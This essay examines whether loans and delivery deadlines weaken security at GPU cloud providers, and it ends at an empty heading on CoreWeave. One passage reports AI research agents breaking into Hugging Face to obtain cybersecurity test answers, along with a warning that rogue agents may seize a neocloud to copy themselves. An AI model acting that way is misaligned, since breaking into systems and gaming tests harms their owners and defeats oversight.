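# Do debt and rapid growth lead GPU cloud providers to neglect security?

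## GPU clouds, how they borrow, and what security debt means

A GPU cloud provider, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out the chips on which AI developers train and run their models. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, and the provider installs them by the thousand in data centers. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and IREN are well-known examples. Some have grown very fast. CoreWeave's revenue rose more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and loans paid for most of the hardware. These companies also hold their customers' models and training data, so a break-in at one provider can expose many other firms.

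Critics suspect that loans and delivery dates lead providers to put off security work. Others accept that security is weak in places but blame inexperience, since several of these firms mined cryptocurrency until recently and a few newcomers came from outside computing.

### What a GPU cloud sells

The large general cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them, go by the name of hyperscalers. They sell storage, databases and computing of every kind to every kind of business. A GPU cloud sells a short list. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud*, a hyperscaler's catalog runs to millions of items, while a neocloud concentrates on a few GPU configurations, keeps its overhead low and often brings new capacity into service in weeks where others need months. In early 2025 an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 servers cost about a third as much at a neocloud as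 at a hyperscaler. That gap may have moved since. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, report that H100 rents began to rise in 2026 because demand had outrun supply. (Burch works for an investment firm and Margulies runs a computing company, so both have a stake in the market they describe.)

Nebius says its customers range from AI startups to enterprises, with AI labs and big technology companies signing the large long-term contracts. Hyperscalers are among the biggest renters because they cannot build fast enough to meet their own demand. Microsoft accounted for about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

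Many customers want bare metal, meaning whole physical servers on which they control the software. Burch and Margulies call it the most popular way to buy AI computing. An ordinary cloud server runs a hypervisor, software that divides one machine among several customers and keeps them apart. Bare metal comes without one, which makes the machine faster but means that customers must be separated another way. CoreWeave, for instance, uses dedicated processors that handle network traffic to enforce tenant isolation, the controls that stop one customer of a shared cloud from reaching another's data or machines. The customer maintains the software on its own servers, while the provider remains responsible for the building, the network, the shared storage, the firmware, and anything the previous customer may have left on the machines.

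### From signed contract to first payment

In November 2025, IREN, a former bitcoin miner, announced a five-year contract to supply Microsoft with GPUs at a site in Texas for about $9.7 billion, including a 20% prepayment (IREN, 2025). Such contracts are normally take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the agreed sum whether or not it uses the machines.

That promise makes borrowing possible. GPUs lose value too quickly to be good collateral, as Burch and Margulies explain, so lenders rely mainly on the customer contract and the customer's credit. The provider typically sets up a separate company to hold the contract and the GPUs. If the provider defaults, the lenders take over that company and collect the customer's payments. A new provider can get stuck because lenders want a signed contract first, many customers will not sign until they have seen the chips in a building, and the provider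 cannot buy chips without a loan.

The provider then orders the chips. IREN announced a $5.8 billion order with Dell for GPUs and related equipment on the same day as its Microsoft contract. Deliveries were to start in March 2026, and IREN guaranteed payment unconditionally, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*. From the order until the customer takes delivery of the cluster, a provider has large obligations and no income from it.

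Installation can be quick. Before its 2025 share listing, CoreWeave told investors that it could make new chips available to customers as little as two weeks after the servers arrived, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. Preparing the building, power and cooling takes much longer. IREN delivered the first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft in August 2026, about nine months after signing, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026).

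Before a customer accepts a cluster, someone has to show that it works. IREN's first installment had earned Nvidia's "Exemplar Cloud" status, and CoreWeave describes that program as a benchmark that compares training and inference (running a finished model) against reference targets. A cluster could do well on such a benchmark even if its management controllers, the small built-in computers that operators use to restart and reprogram each server, still had their factory passwords.

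The provider receives the prepayment early but books it as deferred revenue, in effect a debt of service owed to the customer. Revenue starts only when the cluster is available, and the monthly payments follow. A late provider can lose more than the revenue from the missed months. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft may claim service credits or cancel individual installments if Nebius misses its delivery schedule. The terms in Nebius's filing, which Equibles reproduces, are a little milder, since Microsoft may cancel a service only after a grace period and only if Nebius cannot offer other capacity instead.

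Security work is spread across this sequence. The table shows where the main jobs usually belong and what it costs to delay the cluster for them.

| Stage | Security work | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Design tenant isolation; hire security staff | None under the contract |
| Loan and chip order | Settle who may reach the machines; set firmware requirements | Small, if the building is not ready anyway |
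| Installation | Change factory passwords, update firmware, separate the management network, switch on logging | Lost rent, possibly credits or cancellation |
| Acceptance | Try to break from one customer's area into another's, and fix what turns up | The same |
| In service | Patch, monitor, clean servers between customers | Some paying machines go offline |

So the security tasks that most directly affect a new cluster fall in the weeks when time is shortest. An operator whose engineers automated these steps beforehand can finish them quickly on every new rack. Otherwise, staff must do them by hand under deadline, or open the cluster and return to them later, when a customer's work is already running on the machines.

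### How the loans work

Leverage is how much of a company is financed by debt rather than by its owners' money. If a provider buys $100 million of servers with $80 million of loans and $20 million from shareholders, it gets five times as many servers as the shareholders' money alone would buy. It also owes interest and repayments on the $80 million whether or not the servers bring in revenue.

CoreWeave did most of its early borrowing through delayed-draw loans, in which the lender commits a total at the start and pays it out in stages, typically as the provider buys chips for signed contracts. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who tracks the company's filings, compares the arrangement to a mortgage. The GPUs and the customer contract back the loan, and the customer's payments clear it by the time the contract ends. But Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion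 Loan Facility* (2026) indicates that a loan CoreWeave arranged in August 2026 outlasts the contracts behind it. The company will need renewals or new customers to finish paying that loan.

A covenant is a condition in a loan that the borrower must keep to avoid default. A common one sets a floor under the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period:

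coverage ratio = (revenue − running costs) ÷ (interest + repayments due)

A hypothetical cluster brings in $36 million a quarter, costs $6 million to run and owes $24 million in debt payments. After running costs, it has $30 million to cover those payments, a ratio of 1.25, and the loan covenant requires at least 1.10. If the cluster opens two weeks late in a thirteen-week quarter, revenue falls to about $30.5 million and the ratio drops to 1.02, which breaches the covenant. If it opens on time and the provider hires ten security engineers at $300,000 a year each, the added $750,000 a quarter lowers the ratio only to 1.22. On these numbers, a two-week delay is a far greater risk to the loan than the cost of the security team. Real lenders can reduce the effect of a delay by starting repayments only once the customer pays, so the risk depends heavily on the loan's terms.

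Backlog is revenue that a provider has under signed contracts but has not yet earned. CoreWeave had $66.8 billion of it at the end of 2025, about thirteen times that year's revenue. CoreWeave defines this figure as conditional on delivering the service and keeping it available. A large backlog is therefore a sign of success, but it also means the provider has many deadlines to meet.

Financing pressure is the combined constraint that loans, interest and the need for new capital place on a company's spending and timetable. It is different from deadline pressure, since a provider funded entirely by its shareholders would face the same delivery date if it signed the same contract with the same cancellation clause. Debt adds payments that are due whether or not the provider delivers on time, and a lender who, like the customer, can act if it delivers late. Hyperscalers face less of this pressure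 because they can pay for data centers out of their other businesses and borrow more cheaply.

### Security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in a conference report on a program for managing investment portfolios. He compared shipping a first draft of code to borrowing money. A little of this debt speeds up development, provided the programmers soon rewrite the draft. If they don't, every later change takes extra effort, which is the interest on the debt. Programmers came to call this technical debt.

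Security debt applies the idea of technical debt to security. It is known or foreseeable security work that a company has put off, leaving itself exposed until someone does it. Clumsy code slows developers down every week, so they have a reason to fix it, but an open management port may cause no trouble for three years and then lead to a breach that drives away the company's largest customer. Part of the loss may also fall on customers whose data leaks, who had no say in the delay.

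Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws, uses a narrower measure that has become a common reference point. It counts a known flaw as security debt once it has stayed open for more than a year. Veracode (2024) found such debt at 71% of organizations. The share rose to 74% in 2025 and 82% in 2026, according to Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which draws on scans of 1.6 million applications. Security debt was present in 49% of individual applications, and 60% of organizations had what Veracode calls critical debt, which is security debt in flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit.

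These figures describe application code, not data centers, and they come from a firm that sells the remedy. They are still useful as a base rate. If four in five organizations have year-old flaws, finding some at a GPU cloud is weak evidence about GPU clouds in particular. The one-year threshold also suits this industry badly. A cluster that opened in August 2026 cannot show any debt of its own until August 2027, however much security work its builders skipped. A company that never scans its systems would also show no debt, because it has no known flaws.

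The age of a flaw also doesn't show why it is still there. Veracode attributes the rise mainly to limited capacity, because teams find flaws faster than they can fix them and have to leave even dangerous ones open. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* (chief information security officers) describes something closer to a decision, with items that have survived several planning cycles and been repeatedly deferred around release dates. Neither description covers work that nobody at the company knew about, and the dispute over GPU clouds is about whether the companies knew what they were leaving undone.

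In a hypothetical case, an operator opens a new cluster with the servers' management controllers on the same network as everything else. An engineer objects and files a request to move them to their own network once the customer has launched. After the launch, when the next cluster arrives, the engineer's manager moves the request to the following quarter. The company knew about the risk and deliberately postponed the fix because it preferred to meet the delivery date.

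In the other case, an operator rents out bare-metal servers and erases the disks whenever a customer leaves. Nobody on the staff knows that altered firmware in a management controller can survive the erasure and remain for the next customer. Because they didn't knowingly postpone a fix, a later deadline or a cheaper loan would not have helped. A colleague who had run such a service before might have caught the problem in the first week.

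The two failures can look alike from outside, because a tester sees only the open network or the altered firmware. Internal records such as dated requests, budgets and hiring plans are needed to tell them apart, and even then some cases fall in between. If the second operator had planned to hire an experienced security engineer but left the post empty to save money for a loan payment, financing pressure would be partly responsible for its ignorance. The definition of security debt therefore has to include foreseeable work as well as known work. Once a tester has told the operator about the firmware, leaving it unfixed counts as postponement rather than ignorance.

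### Three separate claims

The suspicion that debt and rapid growth lead GPU clouds to neglect security contains three claims, and whether one is true does not settle whether the next is.

1. Security at GPU clouds is weak. This needs a comparison, with hyperscalers or with other companies of the same age, since almost every organization has something unfixed.

2. Growth made it weak. The evidence would be controls that slipped as a provider added clusters, or providers that grew faster and did worse than equally experienced rivals. Inexperience is the main competing explanation, and it is hard to rule out because the fastest-growing firms are usually also the newest to the work.

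3. Debt made it weaker than growth alone would have. The ideal comparison is between two providers with similar experience, growth and delivery dates, one building on loans and the other on its owners' money. Such pairs are scarce, because providers borrow in order to grow. The effect could even run the other way, if lenders insist on controls or if borrowed money pays for a security team that the company could not otherwise afford.

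## The argument that debt and delivery deadlines crowd out security

Different people make different parts of the argument that debt and deadlines weaken security at GPU clouds. Critics of the industry's finances argue that heavily indebted providers sell nearly the same product to a few very large buyers, so they have to compete on price. When margins shrink, a company cuts spending on work that brings in no revenue, and risk management is an obvious candidate.

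Falling prices are the weakest part of the argument, at least for now. Rents rose in 2026, and *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), describes a market with no spare GPUs. Providers can still run short of cash in a seller's market. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the provider Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, yet neoclouds are spending cash far faster than it comes in. Investors also worry about the borrowing, The Information reported in *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, but they fear a shakeout among providers rather than a security breach. The financial argument therefore now depends more on the cost of expansion and interest than on low prices.

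Jordan Nanos, lead author of the SemiAnalysis ratings, supports the part of the argument about deadlines. In an interview, Nanos and the hosts treated rapid delivery as essential to a neocloud's economics, according to theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, and Nanos also warned of significant security gaps at the providers. Those gaps could still be due to carelessness. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) come closer to showing that haste caused them. They mention a provider that blamed haste for a missing network key, and they tell the industry that repairs will take time and, in some cases, money.

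OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a post on September 1, 2026, which Nanos and colleagues reprinted, that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully will try to take over a neocloud "to run more copies" of themselves. He urged the providers to strengthen their defenses greatly and asked companies whose models are good at cybersecurity to help.

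Some precursors to that scenario have already occurred. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes such break-ins and break-outs, which have happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical and is closer to what Sutskever describes. Sutskever does not mention debt, and the warning would apply equally to a badly defended provider that had none. The scenario matters to the argument because it makes the possible loss much larger, and because most of that loss would fall on people who never did business with the provider.

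### How the pressure could reach security work

The most obvious way debt could crowd out security is by using up cash. According to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, a bare-metal provider with no debt keeps about 65 cents of each dollar of rent after direct costs, but only 8 cents after subtracting the chips' loss of value. Returns go flat if prices slip a little or if customers use less than 80% of the capacity, and interest quickly uses up any remaining margin.

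New loans may do little for security, because lenders typically release the money against chip purchases. The provider then has to pay for engineers, audits and spare machines from the cash left after interest, so a provider short of cash would tend to skip spending that earns nothing, such as outside audits and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) lists the lack of a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, which outside auditors issue to companies with basic security processes, among the critical failures that can keep a provider off its recommended list. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that ran a paid bounty program. But they also accuse Amazon, which is not short of cash, of being cheap about bounties.

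According to Analysys Mason (2026), standard designs and factory-built modules have cut data center construction from 24 months or more to about 12 or less, which lowers financing costs and brings in revenue sooner. Shorter builds also leave fewer months to design tenant isolation, and the final tests still fall just before handover.

The ratings give some evidence of that haste. In August 2025 the SemiAnalysis testers sent providers a list of everything they would check. Nanos and colleagues write that some companies that had never installed Slurm, a standard program for assigning jobs to a cluster's machines, first tried it about a week before handing over a cluster, and that even more were patching critical security flaws they had just learned about from the testers. This supports the argument only weakly. The testers believe that many providers delayed the handover for weeks to prepare.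 If so, these companies were willing to accept a delay when a rating depended on it. And if the providers did not know about the flaws before, they had not been putting off the repairs.

Skilled staff are a third bottleneck, and money cannot always relieve it in time. The engineers best able to secure a cluster are those who understand its network, firmware and scheduling software, but they are also needed for the next cluster. Suppose a team can properly harden one cluster a month and the provider opens eighteen in a year. Six are unfinished at the end of the year, even though nobody decided to neglect them. Growth alone causes this backlog, and debt contributes only by making the growth possible.

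A team in that position may also never find time for the automation that would save it work later. Only a handful of the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others patched once a month or less often. That pattern is equally consistent with an overworked team and one that sees nothing wrong with monthly patching.

The last channel is that a breach can harm people other than the provider. Bare-metal customers do more of their own security work than traditional cloud customers, as Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* points out (Cisco sells products for this work). But they cannot repair the provider's shared network. Some companies also rent GPUs to run AI models for the public, and an intruder who reached their machines could read the prompts or alter the replies of users who may never have heard of the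 provider. Debt can widen the gap between the provider's loss and everyone else's, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a breach destroys a company that borrowed most of its capital, its lenders bear much of the financial loss.

### What scarce cash does to a security budget

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a simple model of how much a company should spend on security. Let z be the spending, S(z) the probability of a breach after that spending, and L the company's own loss if the breach happens. The company wants to minimize the expected loss plus the spending, S(z)L + z. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

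−S′(z)L = 1

Here S′(z) is the change in breach probability per extra dollar of security spending. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so the first dollars reduce that probability the most.

In their model a dollar costs a dollar. A company short of cash faces a higher price, because money it spends on security is money it cannot use for something more urgent. One extra term captures this. Let k be the extra value of a dollar spent elsewhere, so that k = 0 means cash is plentiful and k = 1 means a dollar elsewhere is worth two. The company now minimizes S(z)L + (1 + k)z, and the condition becomes:

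−S′(z)L = 1 + k

The inputs that follow are illustrative and describe no real provider. Suppose that S(z) = 0.10/(1 + z/$5m) and L = $400 million. With no spending, the chance of a breach during the year is 10%. The first $5 million halves it, and the next $5 million brings it down only to 3.3%. Solving the condition for z gives:

z = $5m × (√(8/(1 + k)) − 1)

With plentiful cash, the provider spends $9.1 million on security and has a 3.5% chance of a breach. At k = 1, it spends $5.0 million and has a 5.0% chance. With this function, the breach probability is proportional to the square root of 1 + k, so doubling the value of cash elsewhere makes a breach about 41% more likely. This holds for any L large enough to justify some security spending in both cases.

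Interest alone is too small to justify k = 1. CoreWeave's newest borrowing costs about 9% a year, according to the investor newsletter *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If a provider can borrow freely at that rate, a dollar it saves on security is worth $1.09 a year later, so k is 0.09 and security spending falls only from $9.1 million to $8.5 million.

Suppose a provider cannot borrow freely, and lenders will put up only four dollars for every dollar of its own money. A dollar spent on security could then have bought five dollars' worth of servers. If each dollar of servers eventually earns 20 cents more than it costs, interest included, the provider has given up a dollar of profit, and k is 1. This can happen at a healthy company with profitable contracts to fill, because leverage multiplies what it gains by filling them. Fear of default can also raise k,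 if one missing dollar might breach a covenant. The equation gives the same answer in both cases, so we cannot tell from a low security budget whether growth or debt was the cause.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that security has no fixed costs, so even a small sum buys a little protection. But much of the security a GPU cloud needs has a high minimum cost. Round-the-clock monitoring, for instance, takes several people to cover even one week. Suppose the provider must pay a fixed $8 million before any other spending has an effect. With plentiful cash, security is still worth paying for, because the fixed cost, the further $9.1 million and the remaining expected loss total about $31 million, against an expected loss of $40 million from doing nothing. At k = 1, every dollar of spending counts double and the total rises to $46 million, so the provider does better by spending nothing, and the breach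 probability stays at 10%. With fixed costs, then, a shortage of cash could lead the provider to forgo a whole control, whereas in the model without them it only reduces the security budget.

L leaves out losses to others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later version of the model that adds the costs a breach imposes on other organizations and individuals. If those costs are $1.2 billion in the example, the best amount for the company to spend, from society's point of view, is $23.3 million.

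| Illustrative case | Loss counted | k | Best spending | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful cash | $400m | 0 | $9.1m | 3.5% |
| Free borrowing at 9% | $400m | 0.09 | $8.5m | 3.7% |
| A dollar elsewhere is worth two | $400m | 1 | $5.0m | 5.0% |
| The same, with a fixed cost of $8m | $400m | 1 | nothing | 10% |
| Plentiful cash, others' losses included | $1.6bn | 0 | $23.3m | 1.8% |

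On these numbers, ignoring other people's losses lowers security spending by $14 million, while scarce cash without fixed costs lowers it by $4 million. A provider with no debt would also ignore those losses, so showing that a GPU cloud spends less than the public interest requires is not enough to show that its loans are to blame.

The model is weakest for the largest losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a company facing one would not weigh it like an ordinary expense, so the model does not cover Sutskever's scenario. They also concede that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities or the size of a very large loss, and that they did not cover a single investment that protects several sets of data with correlated risks. Securing a GPU cloud's shared network is such an investment, since one mistake can expose every customer on it. The model also covers only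 a single period, so it cannot show postponed work accumulating from year to year, and it assumes that managers know how much protection each dollar buys.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of breach functions, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the loss a company would expect if it did nothing. The first case in the table is within that limit, at 23%. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed an example in which a company should spend up to 50%, so a provider cannot cite the 37% figure as proof that a larger budget would be wasteful.

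### What a late cluster costs

The cost of a delay is easier to estimate than the cost of a breach. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs that rent for an illustrative $2.50 an hour each earns $600,000 a day. Leaving it idle for two weeks of security work would lose $8.4 million in rent, nearly the whole year's security budget in the case with plentiful cash. The $2.50 rate is, if anything, low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the H100 in mid-October.

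The provider may eventually recover part of the $8.4 million. If the contract runs for a fixed term from the day of handover, the customer still pays for the same number of months, only later. The provider then loses two weeks at the end of the chips' useful life, when they rent for less. But its loan payments may come due before the delayed revenue arrives, so its cash can still fall short by the full amount this quarter.

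Once the cluster is open, interruptions cost much less than the two-week wait. An hour with every machine offline costs $25,000 in rent. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Wen, 2026) estimates that a large training job may need another 10 to 15 minutes to restart. The job also loses whatever it computed since its last checkpoint. Some repairs, such as rebuilding the network so that customers cannot see each other, take far longer than an hour. Still, the difference in cost explains why a manager might open an unfinished cluster on purpose.

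The earlier figures give a limit on how long the provider can sensibly postpone the security work. Suppose the two weeks of work would cut the yearly breach probability from 10% to 3.5%. Leaving it undone then costs the provider about $26 million a year in expected losses, or a little over $2 million a month. Opening on time and doing the work afterward is cheaper than waiting if the provider finishes it within about four months. If the provider also counted the $1.2 billion of losses to others, it would have about one month. The danger is that another cluster will be due by then. If the same engineers have to prepare it, finishing the old work would delay rent from the new cluster, and the manager would face the original choice again.

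Debt makes delays more expensive for a whole company, just as it did for the single late cluster that broke its covenant. If a provider with a coverage ratio of 1.5 and $1 billion a year in debt payments opened all its clusters two months late, and the payments stayed the same, it would lose a sixth of the year's cash and the ratio would fall to 1.25. Spending $10 million on extra security staff would lower the ratio by only 0.01. Assuming that every cluster is late is harsh, but even if only a tenth of the business were two months late, the ratio would fall by 0.025, which is still more than the drop from hiring the staff.

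This suggests that deadlines may matter more than spending on staff. If financing pressure does harm security, the harm may show up less in the number of security staff than in the work they hadn't finished when the customer moved in, and in how long it stayed unfinished. Many of the faults that Nanos and colleagues describe are consistent with this, because correcting a network key or updating old software takes attention but very little money. Other faults are not, such as separating customers only by containers, a light form of partition on a shared server, because a provider may have to give up some rentable capacity to fix it.

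The argument holds only if security work delays a cluster's opening. Early preparation and automation can remove much of that delay, so even a heavily indebted provider has a reason to hire a security team early. If a $10 million team saves two weeks on each of two large clusters a year, it brings forward $16.8 million of rent. A provider that still has no such team may lack the cash to pay for it in advance, be unable to find the people, or not have realized that it needs them.

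## The arguments that inexperience is the cause and that growth pays for security

Many operators may not know what a shared cloud needs because they have never run one. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 providers in its first survey, in October 2024, and 169 in March 2025. Nanos and colleagues report that the count reached 209 in November 2025 and 323 in September 2026. At least 199 of the 323, about three in five, were therefore not on the first list. Some may be older companies that SemiAnalysis had overlooked, but many are newcomers.

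Bitcoin miners entered the business with cheap power and large sites, as Nanos and colleagues explain, and by late 2025 many of the biggest had an AI cloud division. Some miners act as landlords, renting space to a company that brings its own hardware and can lock the miner out of the building. Others buy GPUs and rent them out themselves. Because a mine has no customers on its machines and a landlord's tenants manage their own hardware, an operator doesn't learn from either business how to stop one customer, who may have full control of a server, from reaching another customer's server.

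### What the operators seem not to know

The best-documented gap in operators' knowledge concerns InfiniBand, the fast network that links the servers in many GPU clusters. Ordinary Ethernet networks separate customers with virtual networks, which most network engineers can set up, but InfiniBand uses a set of keys. A partition key controls which machines can see each other, a management key stops an outsider's machine from changing device settings, and several others protect other functions. If an operator creates a partition for a new customer but also leaves them in the default partition, their machines can still see all the others there.

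Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, reported a general lack of awareness of these keys and partly blamed Nvidia for publishing little about them. Eight months later, Nanos and colleagues saw little improvement. They also found that employees and contractors with strong InfiniBand skills were scarce, so even a provider with money to spend might have struggled to find help.

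A wish to save on security cannot explain some of the faults, because they damaged the product itself. On five providers' clusters, the SemiAnalysis testers could log in but do almost nothing, because the login software came without a text editor, Python or permission to install anything. These providers had accepted the defaults of a ready-made package. Nanos and colleagues write that the provider that blamed haste for a missing network key had also set up its partitions so badly that the testers' own four machines could not reach each other, although 80 machines were visible on the network. Either haste or ignorance of how partitions work could have produced that result.

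Many of the faults were cheap to fix, which is another argument that inexperience is the cause. The testers describe quite a few as "dead simple". Fixing many of them meant installing a newer version or correcting a setting, and some of the flaws had been public for more than three years. An engineer on $300,000 a year costs about $1,200 a day. If one day's work lowers the yearly chance of a breach by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves the provider an expected $400,000 a year, using the $400 million loss from the earlier example. Skipping the work would make financial sense only if a dollar spent elsewhere brought in more than $330, and an ordinary shortage of cash would not raise returns that high.

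Postponing the work seems sensible only if doing it first would delay the opening of a large cluster, where a day's lost rent can exceed that $400,000. Avoiding such a delay could explain a wrong setting in a cluster that opened last week. It explains less well why the software that the testers found on one running cluster was all at least two years out of date.

Older cloud companies have met most of these problems before. Gladney (2026), in *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, argues that neoclouds' problems are fundamentally ordinary cloud problems. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report results that fit this argument. Researchers at the security company Wiz used a single flaw in Nvidia's container software against more than ten cloud providers. They could not reach other customers at Microsoft's Azure. At Replicate,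 which runs AI models for developers, they reached a limited amount of data and the company detected them. At Paperspace, they could access every customer's models, secrets and source code.

All three had the same flaw, so the difference came from the other defenses behind it, which experienced designers tend to add. But Paperspace belongs to DigitalOcean, which had run a public cloud for more than a decade, so a parent company's experience evidently does not always reach a business it buys.

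### Well-funded novices and indebted veterans

If inexperience is the main cause, a well-funded novice should do badly and a heavily indebted veteran should do well.

Voltage Park may be an example of a provider whose security problems came from inexperience. Its backer is the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Voltage Park*, found container software that was nine months out of date and exposed to a critical flaw, and staff had to intervene manually whenever a machine failed. They also say that the company has turned around, and that a review in 2023 or 2024 would have read very differently. When they complained about the login software, the company's engineers delivered a new version in under 24 hours. The company seems to be improving as it gains experience. But it is only one company, and having a charitable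 backer does not rule out loans or tight deadlines.

CoreWeave comes closest to being both experienced and heavily indebted. SemiAnalysis gives it the top rating, and in early 2025 Patel and colleagues considered it the only company outside the hyperscalers with experience running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s reliably. But its early product made the serious mistake of placing several customers on one Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software that spreads programs across many machines) and separating them only by namespaces, which are little more than labeled compartments. A customer who broke out of a container could then move toward the others. By about 2023 CoreWeave had given each customer a separate Kubernetes cluster.

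Another provider was still making much the same mistake in 2026. It used a product called vCluster to give each customer a private control panel, but the customers still shared servers. According to vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), this went against the software's documentation and the company's explicit recommendations. vCluster has an interest in defending its product, but SemiAnalysis gives the same account. So in this case the provider could have found the necessary knowledge in the documentation.

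A long-established company can still be new to running a GPU cloud. Lambda started in 2012 with facial recognition software and later sold GPU workstations and servers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Lambda* that the company told the testers its team came mainly from building traditional supercomputer-style clusters. That is good preparation for building one large cluster for one customer, but less so for running a service that many customers share. Lambda was still adding InfiniBand security keys when the testers evaluated it, probably in part because Nvidia was about to become a large customer.

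Experience does not prevent every lapse. Azure, too, failed a check for the minimum version of Nvidia's driver, and Microsoft suffered a serious breach in 2023 despite decades in the business. But if inexperience is the cause, veterans should mostly fall behind on upkeep, such as updating drivers, while novices should also make basic design mistakes, such as letting one customer's servers see everyone else's.

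The time a provider takes to fix a fault after a tester reports it also helps to distinguish ignorance from postponement. One provider had exposed information about its customers, including a national intelligence agency, and patched the problem within a week. The provider with the misconfigured vCluster postponed the repair for a few months and needed several reminders, though the repair mainly required upgrading the software and following the maker's advice. Both providers knew that SemiAnalysis might publish, so other companies may well be slower.

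### When growth itself causes the inexperience

An operator may be inexperienced because it grew faster than it could hire and train. Suppose a provider has three clusters and three engineers who have run a shared cloud before. Each can look after one cluster and train one newcomer every six months, and the newcomers can then do the same. After a year the provider has twelve trained engineers. If it has grown to fifteen clusters, three have no trained engineer. If it had grown to only ten, every cluster would have had one. A tester who finds a wrong setting in one of the three will correctly attribute it to inexperience, but slower growth would also have prevented it.

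One provider can get around this limit by hiring from another, but the industry as a whole cannot until more people learn the skills. If experienced people leave, a growing company can also have less expertise in running a cloud than it had a year earlier. In late 2025 SemiAnalysis warned that Crusoe, a former crypto miner, might lose its Gold rating because many of its top engineers were quitting.

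This reply is convincing only for companies that wanted experienced people and could not get them in time. If a provider never saw the need for them, slower growth might only have left it ignorant for longer. Job advertisements give a rough date by which a company had seen the need. Lambda's *Manager, Security Architecture* (2025), advertised in November 2025, listed pay of $297,000 to $495,000 a year plus equity. Crusoe's *Principal Infrastructure Security Engineer* (2026), advertised in June 2026, listed $280,000 to $330,000 plus equity. After those dates, neither company could plausibly claim it didn't know it needed such people.

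### How growth could pay for security

A small provider would struggle to match those salaries, which is one reason to think that growth improves security. Fixed costs also take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue. The $8 million from the earlier example is 10% of $80 million in revenue, but 0.16% of $5 billion. Automation also costs less per server as a company grows, since a program that corrects a wrong setting on 1,000 servers costs little more to run on 10,000.

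Large contracts also give a provider more to lose. In the Gordon and Loeb model from the previous section, a provider with plentiful cash and $400 million at stake spent $9.1 million on security. Suppose a new contract raises the possible loss to $1.6 billion, but expansion also makes cash so scarce that a dollar spent elsewhere is worth two dollars. The best amount to spend on security is now $15 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 3.5% to 2.5%. In this model, growth raises the security budget whenever it multiplies the possible loss by more than it multiplies the value of cash elsewhere.

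However, the same $15 million may have to protect four times as many clusters. This matters little if most of the money pays for automation and central monitoring. But if engineers have to secure each cluster by hand, the provider has less to spend on each one than before, which the model doesn't account for.

Good engineering may bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. According to SemiAnalysis, CoreWeave has charged roughly 10% to 15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors for some managed clusters. On 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, an extra 10% is worth about $22 million a year, more than twice the $9.1 million security budget. Customers also pay that premium for reliability and support, so only part of it can be attributed to security.

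In February 2025, about a month before its share listing, CoreWeave hired Jim Higgins as chief information security officer (CoreWeave, 2025). Higgins had held the same post at Snap and at the payments company Block, and had been a director of product security at Google (CoreWeave, *James Higgins*). A small startup would have struggled to attract someone with that record. The appointment does not show how much money or authority came with the job.

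A new company may also have less old software to protect. In late 2025 CoreWeave wrote that it had "no legacy hypervisors, no inherited complexity". That is plausible for its current platform, but the company had already needed to replace an insecure earlier one. The testers counted an old and a new version of both Lambda's Slurm service and its Kubernetes service. A company that changes its products this quickly can build up old software within a few years.

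### CoreWeave's own case

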